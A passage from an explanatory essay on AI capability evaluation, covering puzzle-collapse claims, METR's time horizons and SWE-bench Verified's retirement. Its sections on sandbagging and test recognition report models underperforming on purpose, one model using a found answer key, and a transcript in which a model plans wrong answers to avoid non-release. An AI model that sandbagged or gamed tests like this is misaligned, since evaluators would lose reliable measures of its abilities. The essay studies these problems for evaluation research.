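The table suggests another explanation, that small errors add up over many moves. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of moves would usually solve the puzzle with five disks but almost never with ten, without any change in how it works. With ten disks, the first mistake typically came around move 100, which is about what a 1% error rate would produce. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which models had to write the first moves of a ten-disk solution, with the disk labels shuffled so that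 they couldn't recite a memorised answer. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate.

On this account, the models had a reliability problem, and the sudden collapse is not evidence that they can't reason. But this account doesn't explain why models went wrong by the fourth move of a river crossing, or why Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks after getting past move 100 with ten.

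Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about a model's ability to work through a problem. They compare accepting a program to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. The objection is fair if the claim is about carrying out a long procedure without help, but a user who only wants the puzzle solved can ask for the program.

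### River crossings with no solution

The river-crossing test had a worse fault. The researchers included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which are impossible to solve under these rules, and counted every answer as a failure. They later removed these puzzles, explaining that the puzzle's structure changes at six pairs, which is a vague way to say that no solution exists. They also correctly noted that the models had mostly failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

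In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro using only solvable crossings. When the boat held four, the model reliably got even 100 pairs across. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of crossings work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

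They also asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so the model didn't have to write one long answer. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model worked together in a dialogue, they struggled from four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a simulator that tracked the disks and blocked illegal moves. Both models failed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once, again because they got stuck in loops. Each setting had only one run, so the exact thresholds are unreliable, but output limits can't explain these failures.

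### Retests on 2026 models

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Accuracy still dropped abruptly past a certain difficulty, often by more than 50%. They argue that real reasoning would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop points to brittle shortcuts. But they also note that errors compound over the many moves of the Tower of Hanoi, which undermines this argument. As the table shows, compounding errors alone can produce an abrupt drop.

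A better harness can move the point of collapse. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the winning strategy and tested only whether they could carry it out. In the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini made few mistakes at any step, so asking for each move separately and taking a vote among several answers worked well. In Checker Jumping, the mistakes clustered on a few moves that a model got wrong more than half the time, and voting can't fix those because most of the votes share the mistake.

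Their harness prompts the model for the next move several times. If the answers differ, it prompts the model to write out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and counts votes until one move leads by three. Looking ahead often exposes a bad move. With 17 checkers on each side, the puzzle takes 323 moves. GPT-5.2 never solved it when producing each move in isolation, but solved it in 80% of runs with the new harness. Different models also made errors on different moves, which suggests that the hard steps are specific to each model rather than inherent in the puzzle.

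These puzzle retests predate the models of autumn 2026. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) includes some of those models and deliberately uses problems without solutions. It tested 12 models on engineering questions about loaded beams and spinning disks. In half of the questions, the beam would already have collapsed or the disk burst, so the right response was "cannot solve". Yang and Wang calculated each limit by two independent methods.

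Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs and none of the 70 possible ones. The older Opus 5 rejected only one of the 20 impossible beams in the main test, although it solved all 20 possible beams and calculated the collapse loads accurately when asked for them separately. In some replies it wrote that the load was above the limit but still marked the problem "solved". When Yang and Wang asked only whether a design was feasible, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs in a new set and none of the possible ones.

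Opus 5 recognises an impossible beam when asked directly, but often doesn't reject one when asked for a complete solution. Someone who had seen only the full answers could easily have reported that it cannot recognise one. The failure still matters to users, because engineering software that relies on the word "solved" would pass along an impossible design.

### Checks before writing "cannot"

These disputes suggest five checks for a researcher who wants to write that a model cannot do something.

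- **Every item has a solution.** A person or a conventional program should solve the whole test first. If some items are impossible on purpose, the model needs a way to decline and the scorer has to give credit for it. The instructions must match the scoring too. Apple's Blocks World prompt asked for the fewest moves, a much harder problem, although the scorer accepted any valid solution.
- **The model has room to answer.** The researcher should compare the length of a correct answer with the output limit, and count cut-offs and time-outs separately from wrong answers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rejected only three of Yang and Wang's 20 impossible beams, but it gave no answer at all to 15. Ten of those ran into a 45-minute time limit, and the other five ended in harness errors.
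- **The elicitation is strong.** Barnett and Thiergart describe a security test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With a better harness it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them over several attempts.
- **There are enough attempts.** Even 25 failures out of 25 leave room for a true success rate of up to about 11%.
- **The models are current.** Academic papers often test models that newer ones have already overtaken, so a claim about "AI" needs the best models available, and a claim about one model needs its version and the date.

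Apple's original paper passed some of these checks and failed others. The researchers ran the puzzles many times and gave the models the solution algorithm, which was a serious effort to find out why they failed. But some puzzles had no solution, others left too little room for the answer, and not letting models answer with a program limited what the failures could show. The later experiments fixed several of these faults and models still failed, so it would be wrong to dismiss the paper as a mistake about token limits.

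### When a model withholds effort

A model may fail every attempt at a task it can do because it isn't really trying, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart describe a hypothetical model that does badly on purpose in hacking tests, which could lead its developer to take too few security precautions. Real models can learn to do something similar. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Van der Weij and colleagues that further training could make a model imitate the abilities of a weaker one fairly closely.

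To check whether a model is underperforming, a researcher can change the stated purpose of a task and keep the work the same. Repeating the same tasks would not expose the problem, because the model could underperform every time. Suppose a model gets identical coding tasks, described once as safety research and once as ordinary product development. If it does clearly worse on the safety versions, the lower score reflects something other than a lack of ability. The comparison would not detect a model that underperforms equally under both descriptions.

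Further training on examples of a task may force a model to show what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for known software flaws, where people can supply the examples, but not for abilities no human has, because nobody can supply examples of them. Mahran also cites experiments that exposed sandbagging by adding random noise to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

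### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from AI companies. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, when it worked out which test it was in, found the answer key and used it. Its correct answers were therefore weak evidence of its ability to research an ordinary question. Anthropic also found internal signs that a model recognised a test in about 26% of problems from one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

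The evaluation differential is the rate of some behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. In an invented example, a model deceives its users in 5% of test runs, and the company's limit is 10%. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model deceives users 25% of the time in ordinary use. The model appears safe in the test when it is well over the limit. Averaging more test runs doesn't help, because they all share the same bias. The tester needs evidence from conditions that the model can't distinguish from real use.

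*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that thinks there is an even chance that its coding model has harmful aims, and that a model with such aims would write insecure code 1% of the time. After 1,000 tests without insecure code, the chance that the model has harmful aims seems to be below 1 in 20,000. But a harmful model that could tell tests from real use would write secure code in all 1,000 tests, so passing them would leave the chance at one half.

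Recognising a test can affect results on tests of ability too. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a transcript in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet learns that scoring above 50% in biology will prevent its release. Its reasoning includes a plan to give some wrong answers, but then suggests that this may be a test of honesty, and the model submits correct answers. Recognising a test led to a more accurate score here, but a model that took it for a test of dangerous knowledge might have kept to the plan.

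### Whether tests give only lower bounds

All this seems to support Barnett and Thiergart's view that tests give only lower bounds on ability. They reason that nobody has a method for telling when elicitation is complete, so another prompt, tool or round of training might always reveal more.

Mahran also proves a limit on what an examiner can learn about the ability to tell things apart, which many other abilities depend on. Suppose a music examiner can hear semitones but nothing finer. A pupil who can't hear a semitone must give the same answer for two notes that the examiner hears as different, so enough questions will expose the gap. But if a pupil can hear quarter-tones and answers as though they can't, the examiner will never find out. Passing the test shows that the pupil hears at least as well as the examiner, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the pupil's hearing.

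Pressing the pupil harder doesn't solve this problem. A more skilled examiner might, but no examiner could catch a pupil who perfectly imitated someone with a worse ear from answers alone. Mahran concludes that behavioural tests can't show that a model lacks an ability unless the model cooperates.

The proof assumes that the model carries no memory from one question to the next. It also allows any pattern of answers that the model's perception permits, even one that a real model might be unable to work out. It shows that perfect concealment is possible in principle, but not how likely it is. A researcher still needs some reason to suspect concealment before treating an ordinary failure as possibly deliberate.

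Nor are lower bounds always secure, as Claude Opus 4.6's use of the BrowseComp answer key shows.

Upper bounds are possible when the claim is narrow enough. A model with a 64,000-token limit can't write an 82,000-token answer in one go, though this follows from arithmetic, not testing. Repeated failures also put a statistical upper bound on the success rate for a fixed model, harness and set of tasks. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle rule out some kinds of misuse, if the testers can draw out more of a model's abilities than any attacker could. They doubt that current tests meet this standard, especially for models that anyone can download and modify.

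The lower-bound argument rules out an unqualified "cannot" but still allows useful negative claims. For example, Apple's researchers could have written that, in June 2025, none of the reasoning models they tested could reliably write out a correct solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi with 64,000 tokens and no tools.

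## METR's time horizon and the length of task a model can finish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs to do it, which puts a ten-second question and a day of programming on one scale. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%.

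METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a horizon of a little under an hour, and the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR predicted that if this trend continued, agents would do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks within five years. Nguyen and Fithian note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that the chart of these horizons became some of the most widely cited evidence about AI progress and helped win support for slowing AI development.

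### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score. The set it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

Professionals then make timed attempts at the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it relied on an expert's estimate for those.

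Each model attempts every task several times, typically six to eight. Reviewers look for runs that passed by tricking the scorer and correct the result. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success p on a task that takes a person time t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

METR fits h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. To stop a large family of near-identical tasks from dominating the result, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

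Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, it is

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With a 50% horizon of h = 12 hours and a slope of β = 0.56, close to the values for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, (1/4)^(1/0.56) is about 0.084, so the 80% horizon is about one hour. With a steeper slope of β = 1, it would be three hours. A user can therefore expect such a model to succeed four times in five on tasks of about an hour, but only if the work resembles METR's tasks.

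METR calculates the margin of error by bootstrapping. A computer randomly draws task families from the existing ones, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It draws with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. METR refits the curve to many such samples and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. This range shows how much the result depends on which tasks METR happened to include, but it doesn't cover errors in the human times.

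### What a 50% horizon does not mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human 12 hours, not to how long a model can work alone. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a human would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

A model with a 12-hour time horizon can also succeed consistently on some 12-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon it then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model tried a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result 83% of the time, while METR's curve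 would predict about 60% if attempts were independent. But a user can't tell from a task's length whether a model will succeed on it.

METR bases task lengths on the times of people who are new to the task. A two-hour task takes a freelancer or a new employee two hours, but someone who already knows the project might need much less. A thousand one-hour maths problems would not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. METR wants tasks whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault.

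Horizons differ widely between kinds of work. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main developers, described its limits for METR (2026). Horizons for maths are similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that involve looking at and operating a computer screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. He estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In one set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price, which should roughly follow the hours it takes, and a model's chance of completing it, and Kwa does not know why.

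Kwa adds that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, especially where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of about 12 seconds for h = 12 hours and β = 0.56, but this result means little. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths. The share of faulty tasks would have to be below 1%, because if 2% were impossible, no model could reach 99%.

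Doubling the horizon doesn't necessarily halve the human work, since the remaining failures may be harder to fix. METR runs separate trials with programmers to study how much time models save their users.

### How models outgrew the tasks

Only 14 of the 170 tasks in METR's first set would take a person eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scorer was easy to trick. The new set had 228 tasks, including 31 that would take at least eight hours. METR had measured human times for just five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

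With the new tasks, METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These changes made progress look faster, shortening the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulties, and considers them an improvement.

The margins grew as models approached the end of the task set. The first three rows below come from the January release, and the fourth comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

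| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

The upper end of the range for Opus 4.6, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of any task in the set, so it comes entirely from extending the curve beyond the data. By May 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because just five of the 228 tasks were that long. A lower bound was the honest way to report this result, since the tasks could no longer measure the model's horizon. METR also added a warning to the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

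METR therefore needed harder tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The update came two weeks after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

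The models did much worse at tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Developers train models heavily by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for answers that a computer can check. Code and mathematics are easy to check this way, but the choice of a research question is hard to check. A set of automatically scored tasks is therefore likely to favour the skills that have improved most. The two judgment tasks help to check for this bias, but they are a small sample. METR found no useful test design among those the models produced. To judge how much that means, a reader would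 need to know how many designs there were and how often the same reviewers would find a colleague's design useful.

### The errors METR found in its own estimates

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculation, and Alexander Barry then reviewed the other choices that might have distorted the results. His note for METR focuses on Opus 4.6, the model whose time horizon was then closest to the length of the longest tasks in the set.

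The mistake was a penalty in the fitting procedure that favoured small values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. Opus 4.6 succeeded on most tasks, so its curve fell to 50% only at lengths where there were few tasks to constrain it, and flattening the curve moved that point to longer tasks. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty had made weaker models' horizons too short, so it had also slightly exaggerated the rate of progress.

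Barry next looked at the shape of the curve. The standard formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and a few such failures force the whole curve to flatten. To show the effect, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. (Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.)

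This is a serious defect in a measure of ability, since a model's headline figure can fall when the model does better. Barry tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. He compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the others and predicting the missing results. A version that gave all models the same slope predicted best.

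About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. Leaving them out changed the 50% horizon by 5–10% for most models, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had improved sharply over Opus 4.5. On two of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 25% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100% on one and 86% on the other. The improvement could be a sign of contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, and Opus 4.6 is strong at similar tasks elsewhere. Barry concludes that the improvement was probably real and that the horizon depends too much on a handful of tasks.

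Barry is least sure about the human times. By his estimate, 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. With errors this large, some of the tasks at the top of the range are probably there because someone overestimated their length, which raises the horizons of the strongest models. He estimated the effect by adding more error, measuring how far the horizon rose, and extrapolating back to zero error. On the standard curve, this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. He considers this only a rough indication and can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

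Most of the results fell within METR's published interval, but this is only mildly reassuring because the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The results also mostly point the same way, so 12 hours was more likely too high than too low, which the interval alone would not have shown. Still, METR did better than most organisations do with a famous number. It corrected the chart, gave the size and direction of the error, made its data and code public, and published the alternatives that made its result look weaker.

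### What outside critics found

The most basic complaint is that the tasks are not enough like real work. In 2025 METR rated them for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a tidy exercise. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model then succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half, and argues that this should have been the headline result because those tasks are closest to what engineers do. This is a fair criticism of how well the time horizon applies to ordinary work, but the models tested are long out of date.

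Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty for a model. METR assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve, called a spline, to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Between about two and 30 minutes the curve was nearly flat, so a half-hour task was barely harder for a model than a two-minute one. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

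Both versions beat the standard approach on all 12 measures of accuracy when tested on families of tasks left out of the fitting. The gains were largest for GPT-4-era models, whose horizons fell in or near the flat stretch. For the strongest models, the methods give nearly the same results.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each model, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how models rank on its tasks and how far apart they are, even where the minutes and hours on its axis are wrong. Nobody knows whether the relation between human time and difficulty stays the same for tasks longer than those in the set, so the units could become misleading again.

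*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalyzes the data with a focus on the human times. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. Including them makes the task times longer and raises models' horizons by 28–47%. Barry's correction for noise pushes horizons the other way, and only an analysis that included both could show which effect is larger. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3.

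The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10% in every version. A mistake that doubles all horizons leaves the doubling time unchanged, because the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task can change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have made such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. METR's public data isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

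The evidence still supports the finding that leading models' horizons have grown exponentially on well-specified software tasks. The growth covers several orders of magnitude, so even errors of a factor of two or three hardly affect the trend. The doubling time depends on the period measured. In version 1.1 it is 196 days from 2019 onwards, 131 from 2023 and 89 from 2024. The horizon of a particular model is much less certain, and Kwa says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. All these analyses use METR's own tasks, so they can't show that progress was equally fast in other work.

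*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four models of progress to METR's time horizon data. The models matched the data almost equally well but gave very different forecasts, so a good fit to past results doesn't show which forecast is right.

METR's formula doesn't explain why longer tasks are harder. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and compared it with a curve on which success decays exponentially with the time a human needs. A constant risk of error per minute would produce this curve, much like the constant risk of error per move in the Tower of Hanoi. Both curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar time horizons, so the results can't show which account of failure is right.

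### How the press and forecasters misread the chart

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said AI was getting "twice as good" about every seven months, but it was the length of the tasks that was doubling. With a slope of β = 0.56, doubling a model's horizon raises its success rate on a task it used to solve half the time to about 60%. Social media posts about the 2025 results dropped the restriction to software and described AI's progress on tasks in general. Marcus criticised this generalisation in *The latest AI scaling graph*, while noting that METR had not made it.

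Newsroom America's and Faisal's summaries are otherwise careful, but both wrongly describe the original chart as showing a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and the four-month rate comes from later analyses of more recent models. Anyone comparing four months with the new figure of 3.6 months would think that progress had hardly sped up since March 2025.

Forecasts of time horizons have been both too high and too low. Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was unreliable, and she didn't take it literally, but Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software-engineering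 tasks longer than eight hours, so her forecast was still too low.

Kwa's own January 2026 summary repeated the paper's projection that horizons would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, in 2030. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would grow from a 40-hour week to a month of work in just over seven months. The longer-run average no longer predicted the near future well, although the shorter-term trend may not last either.

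Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that some forecasters' estimates of METR-style horizons for newer models were too high. The forecasters had based them on the models' scores on a different index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI reported for its own internal research work and 41 times Google's. This is strong evidence against using extrapolated charts to predict what agents can do inside a company. It is weaker evidence against METR's measurements, because the companies' tasks were messier and METR had already warned that horizons would vary greatly between kinds of work.

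Forecasts that use METR's time horizon chart can depend heavily on one guess. Kwa describes a well-known model of AI timelines in which changing one parameter, the rate at which successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, moves the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. The data provide very little evidence about the value of that parameter.

METR has tried to correct these readings. Staff members have spoken to reporters, including Sydney Von Arx, who Thompson recounts saying that people were reading too much into the graph. The page with the chart now explains, among other things, that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. Kwa's list of limitations and the warning about measurements above 16 hours served the same purpose. But a copy of the chart doesn't include the corrections on METR's website, and a reader who sees only a steep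 line and an axis marked in hours has little reason to suspect that the hours are approximate.

### Many scales instead of one

METR's curve gives a model the same chance of success on any two tasks that take a person the same amount of time, even if the tasks are hard for different reasons. For example, one hour-long task may need obscure knowledge of tax law, while another may need a long chain of simple deductions.

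*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on 18 scales. Each scale covers something that can make a question difficult, such as the reasoning or knowledge of a given field it requires, or how unusual it is. Each scale has a written guide that defines its levels, starting from zero for a question that makes no such demand. A language model used these guides to rate thousands of questions from 20 existing benchmarks on all 18 scales.

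The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model and scale, they plotted success against demand and defined the model's ability as the level of demand at which success fell to 50%. A time horizon works the same way, but uses human time instead of rated demand. A model's abilities across the scales form a profile, which might show that it reasons well but knows little chemistry. Because the scales describe the questions and not the models, adding harder questions extends a scale without changing the meaning of its lower levels.

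The researchers trained a simple statistical program on the 18 ratings and each model's past results to predict whether a model would answer a new question correctly. It did better than programs that worked directly from the question's text, especially on kinds of task missing from its training data. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, put its accuracy at about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure needs to be compared with a baseline, because always predicting success for a model that gets 80% of the questions right would be correct 80% of the time.

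A profile is more useful than a horizon for deciding whether to give a model a particular job. It is harder to explain to the public, and 18 lines on a chart would not have attracted as much attention as METR's one line. The method also relies on a language model to rate difficulty correctly, and the researchers tested it on separate questions, not on projects that take an agent days. A rating of the initial instructions would miss how the demands of a long project change as the work goes on, and how an early mistake can make every later step harder.

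## SWE-bench Verified, a coding test its maker gave up

Like METR's measurements, SWE-bench Verified relied on programs that score each task automatically. OpenAI published the coding test in August 2024, and it became a standard part of AI companies' announcements of new models. OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026.

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023 with 2,294 tasks. Each starts from an issue, meaning a bug report or a feature request, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A programmer had already resolved the issue with a patch (a set of changes to the code) and written tests for it. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the patch, and must write its own patch. A program then runs two groups of tests that the model can't see. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second group passed before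 and should still pass, which checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model must pass every test in both groups to complete the task.

### Screening the tasks

The programmers had written these tests to check their own patches, and many of the tests rejected other good solutions. In one issue, a user reported that the library scikit-learn ignored a setting called "copy". To pass the test, the code must give a warning in the exact words the developers agreed on in a later discussion, which the model never sees. A model that only made the setting work would fail.

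OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python programmers checked 1,699 of the tasks. Three people rated each task from 0 to 3 for gaps in the description and for tests that might reject a valid solution. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3, or reported another major problem. That removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for the Verified set.

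With the best open harness, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the Verified ones. The new set had a smaller share of long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar length. The original benchmark had therefore made models look worse than they were. OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, since the projects are public.

### The rise to 97%

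According to Clark's *Automating AI Research*, the best score on the original tasks was about 2% in late 2023. On the Verified set, the best score rose to 74.9% by August 2025 and 80.9% by February 2026, and in April Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9%. *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from Vals AI, a company that runs its own tests, ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0% on 1 September 2026. Ten models had reached 92% by then, and Vals AI stopped testing new models on the benchmark because it was saturated.

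The few remaining failures had little to do with difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 45 tasks that would take a programmer more than an hour, but missed about 3% of those that would take less than 15 minutes.

### OpenAI's audit

Progress had slowed before the last jump in scores, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks had caused the slowdown. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

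In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests look for a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem but uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description left out. One of these tasks came from a patch that fixed three issues, but its description covers only one. The other seven had assorted faults.

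The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, not to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500. The 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit probably have fewer overly strict tests, because o3 usually passed them, but some could have tests that accept bad patches. Epoch AI is a research group that runs its own evaluations. Its page *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% for the error rate and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

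If all 82 faulty tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%. A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had expected scores to level off well below 100% and was not sure 93.9% was possible. But Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it solved at least 67 of the 82. It may have guessed many of the missing requirements from the surrounding code or learned the expected answers in training, but we can't tell which from the score alone.

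OpenAI did find signs of the second explanation in earlier models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter called `edit_only` that isn't in the task description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the web framework in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task, over 15 turns each. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a snippet of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced a task's fix and details of its description from the identification number alone.

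The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. But OpenAI's evidence also counted against its own model, and anyone can check the faulty tests it described because the tasks are public.

### How researchers detect contamination

A model that recites a fix has almost certainly seen it, but it might have been able to write the fix anyway, so the recitation doesn't show how much contamination raised its score. OpenAI published striking examples without saying how many tasks each model could recall. GPT-5, which questioned the models, had the answers and could have given them away, although another model checked the strongest cases for this. A model that doesn't recite a fix may still have seen it, and might recite it if prompted differently.

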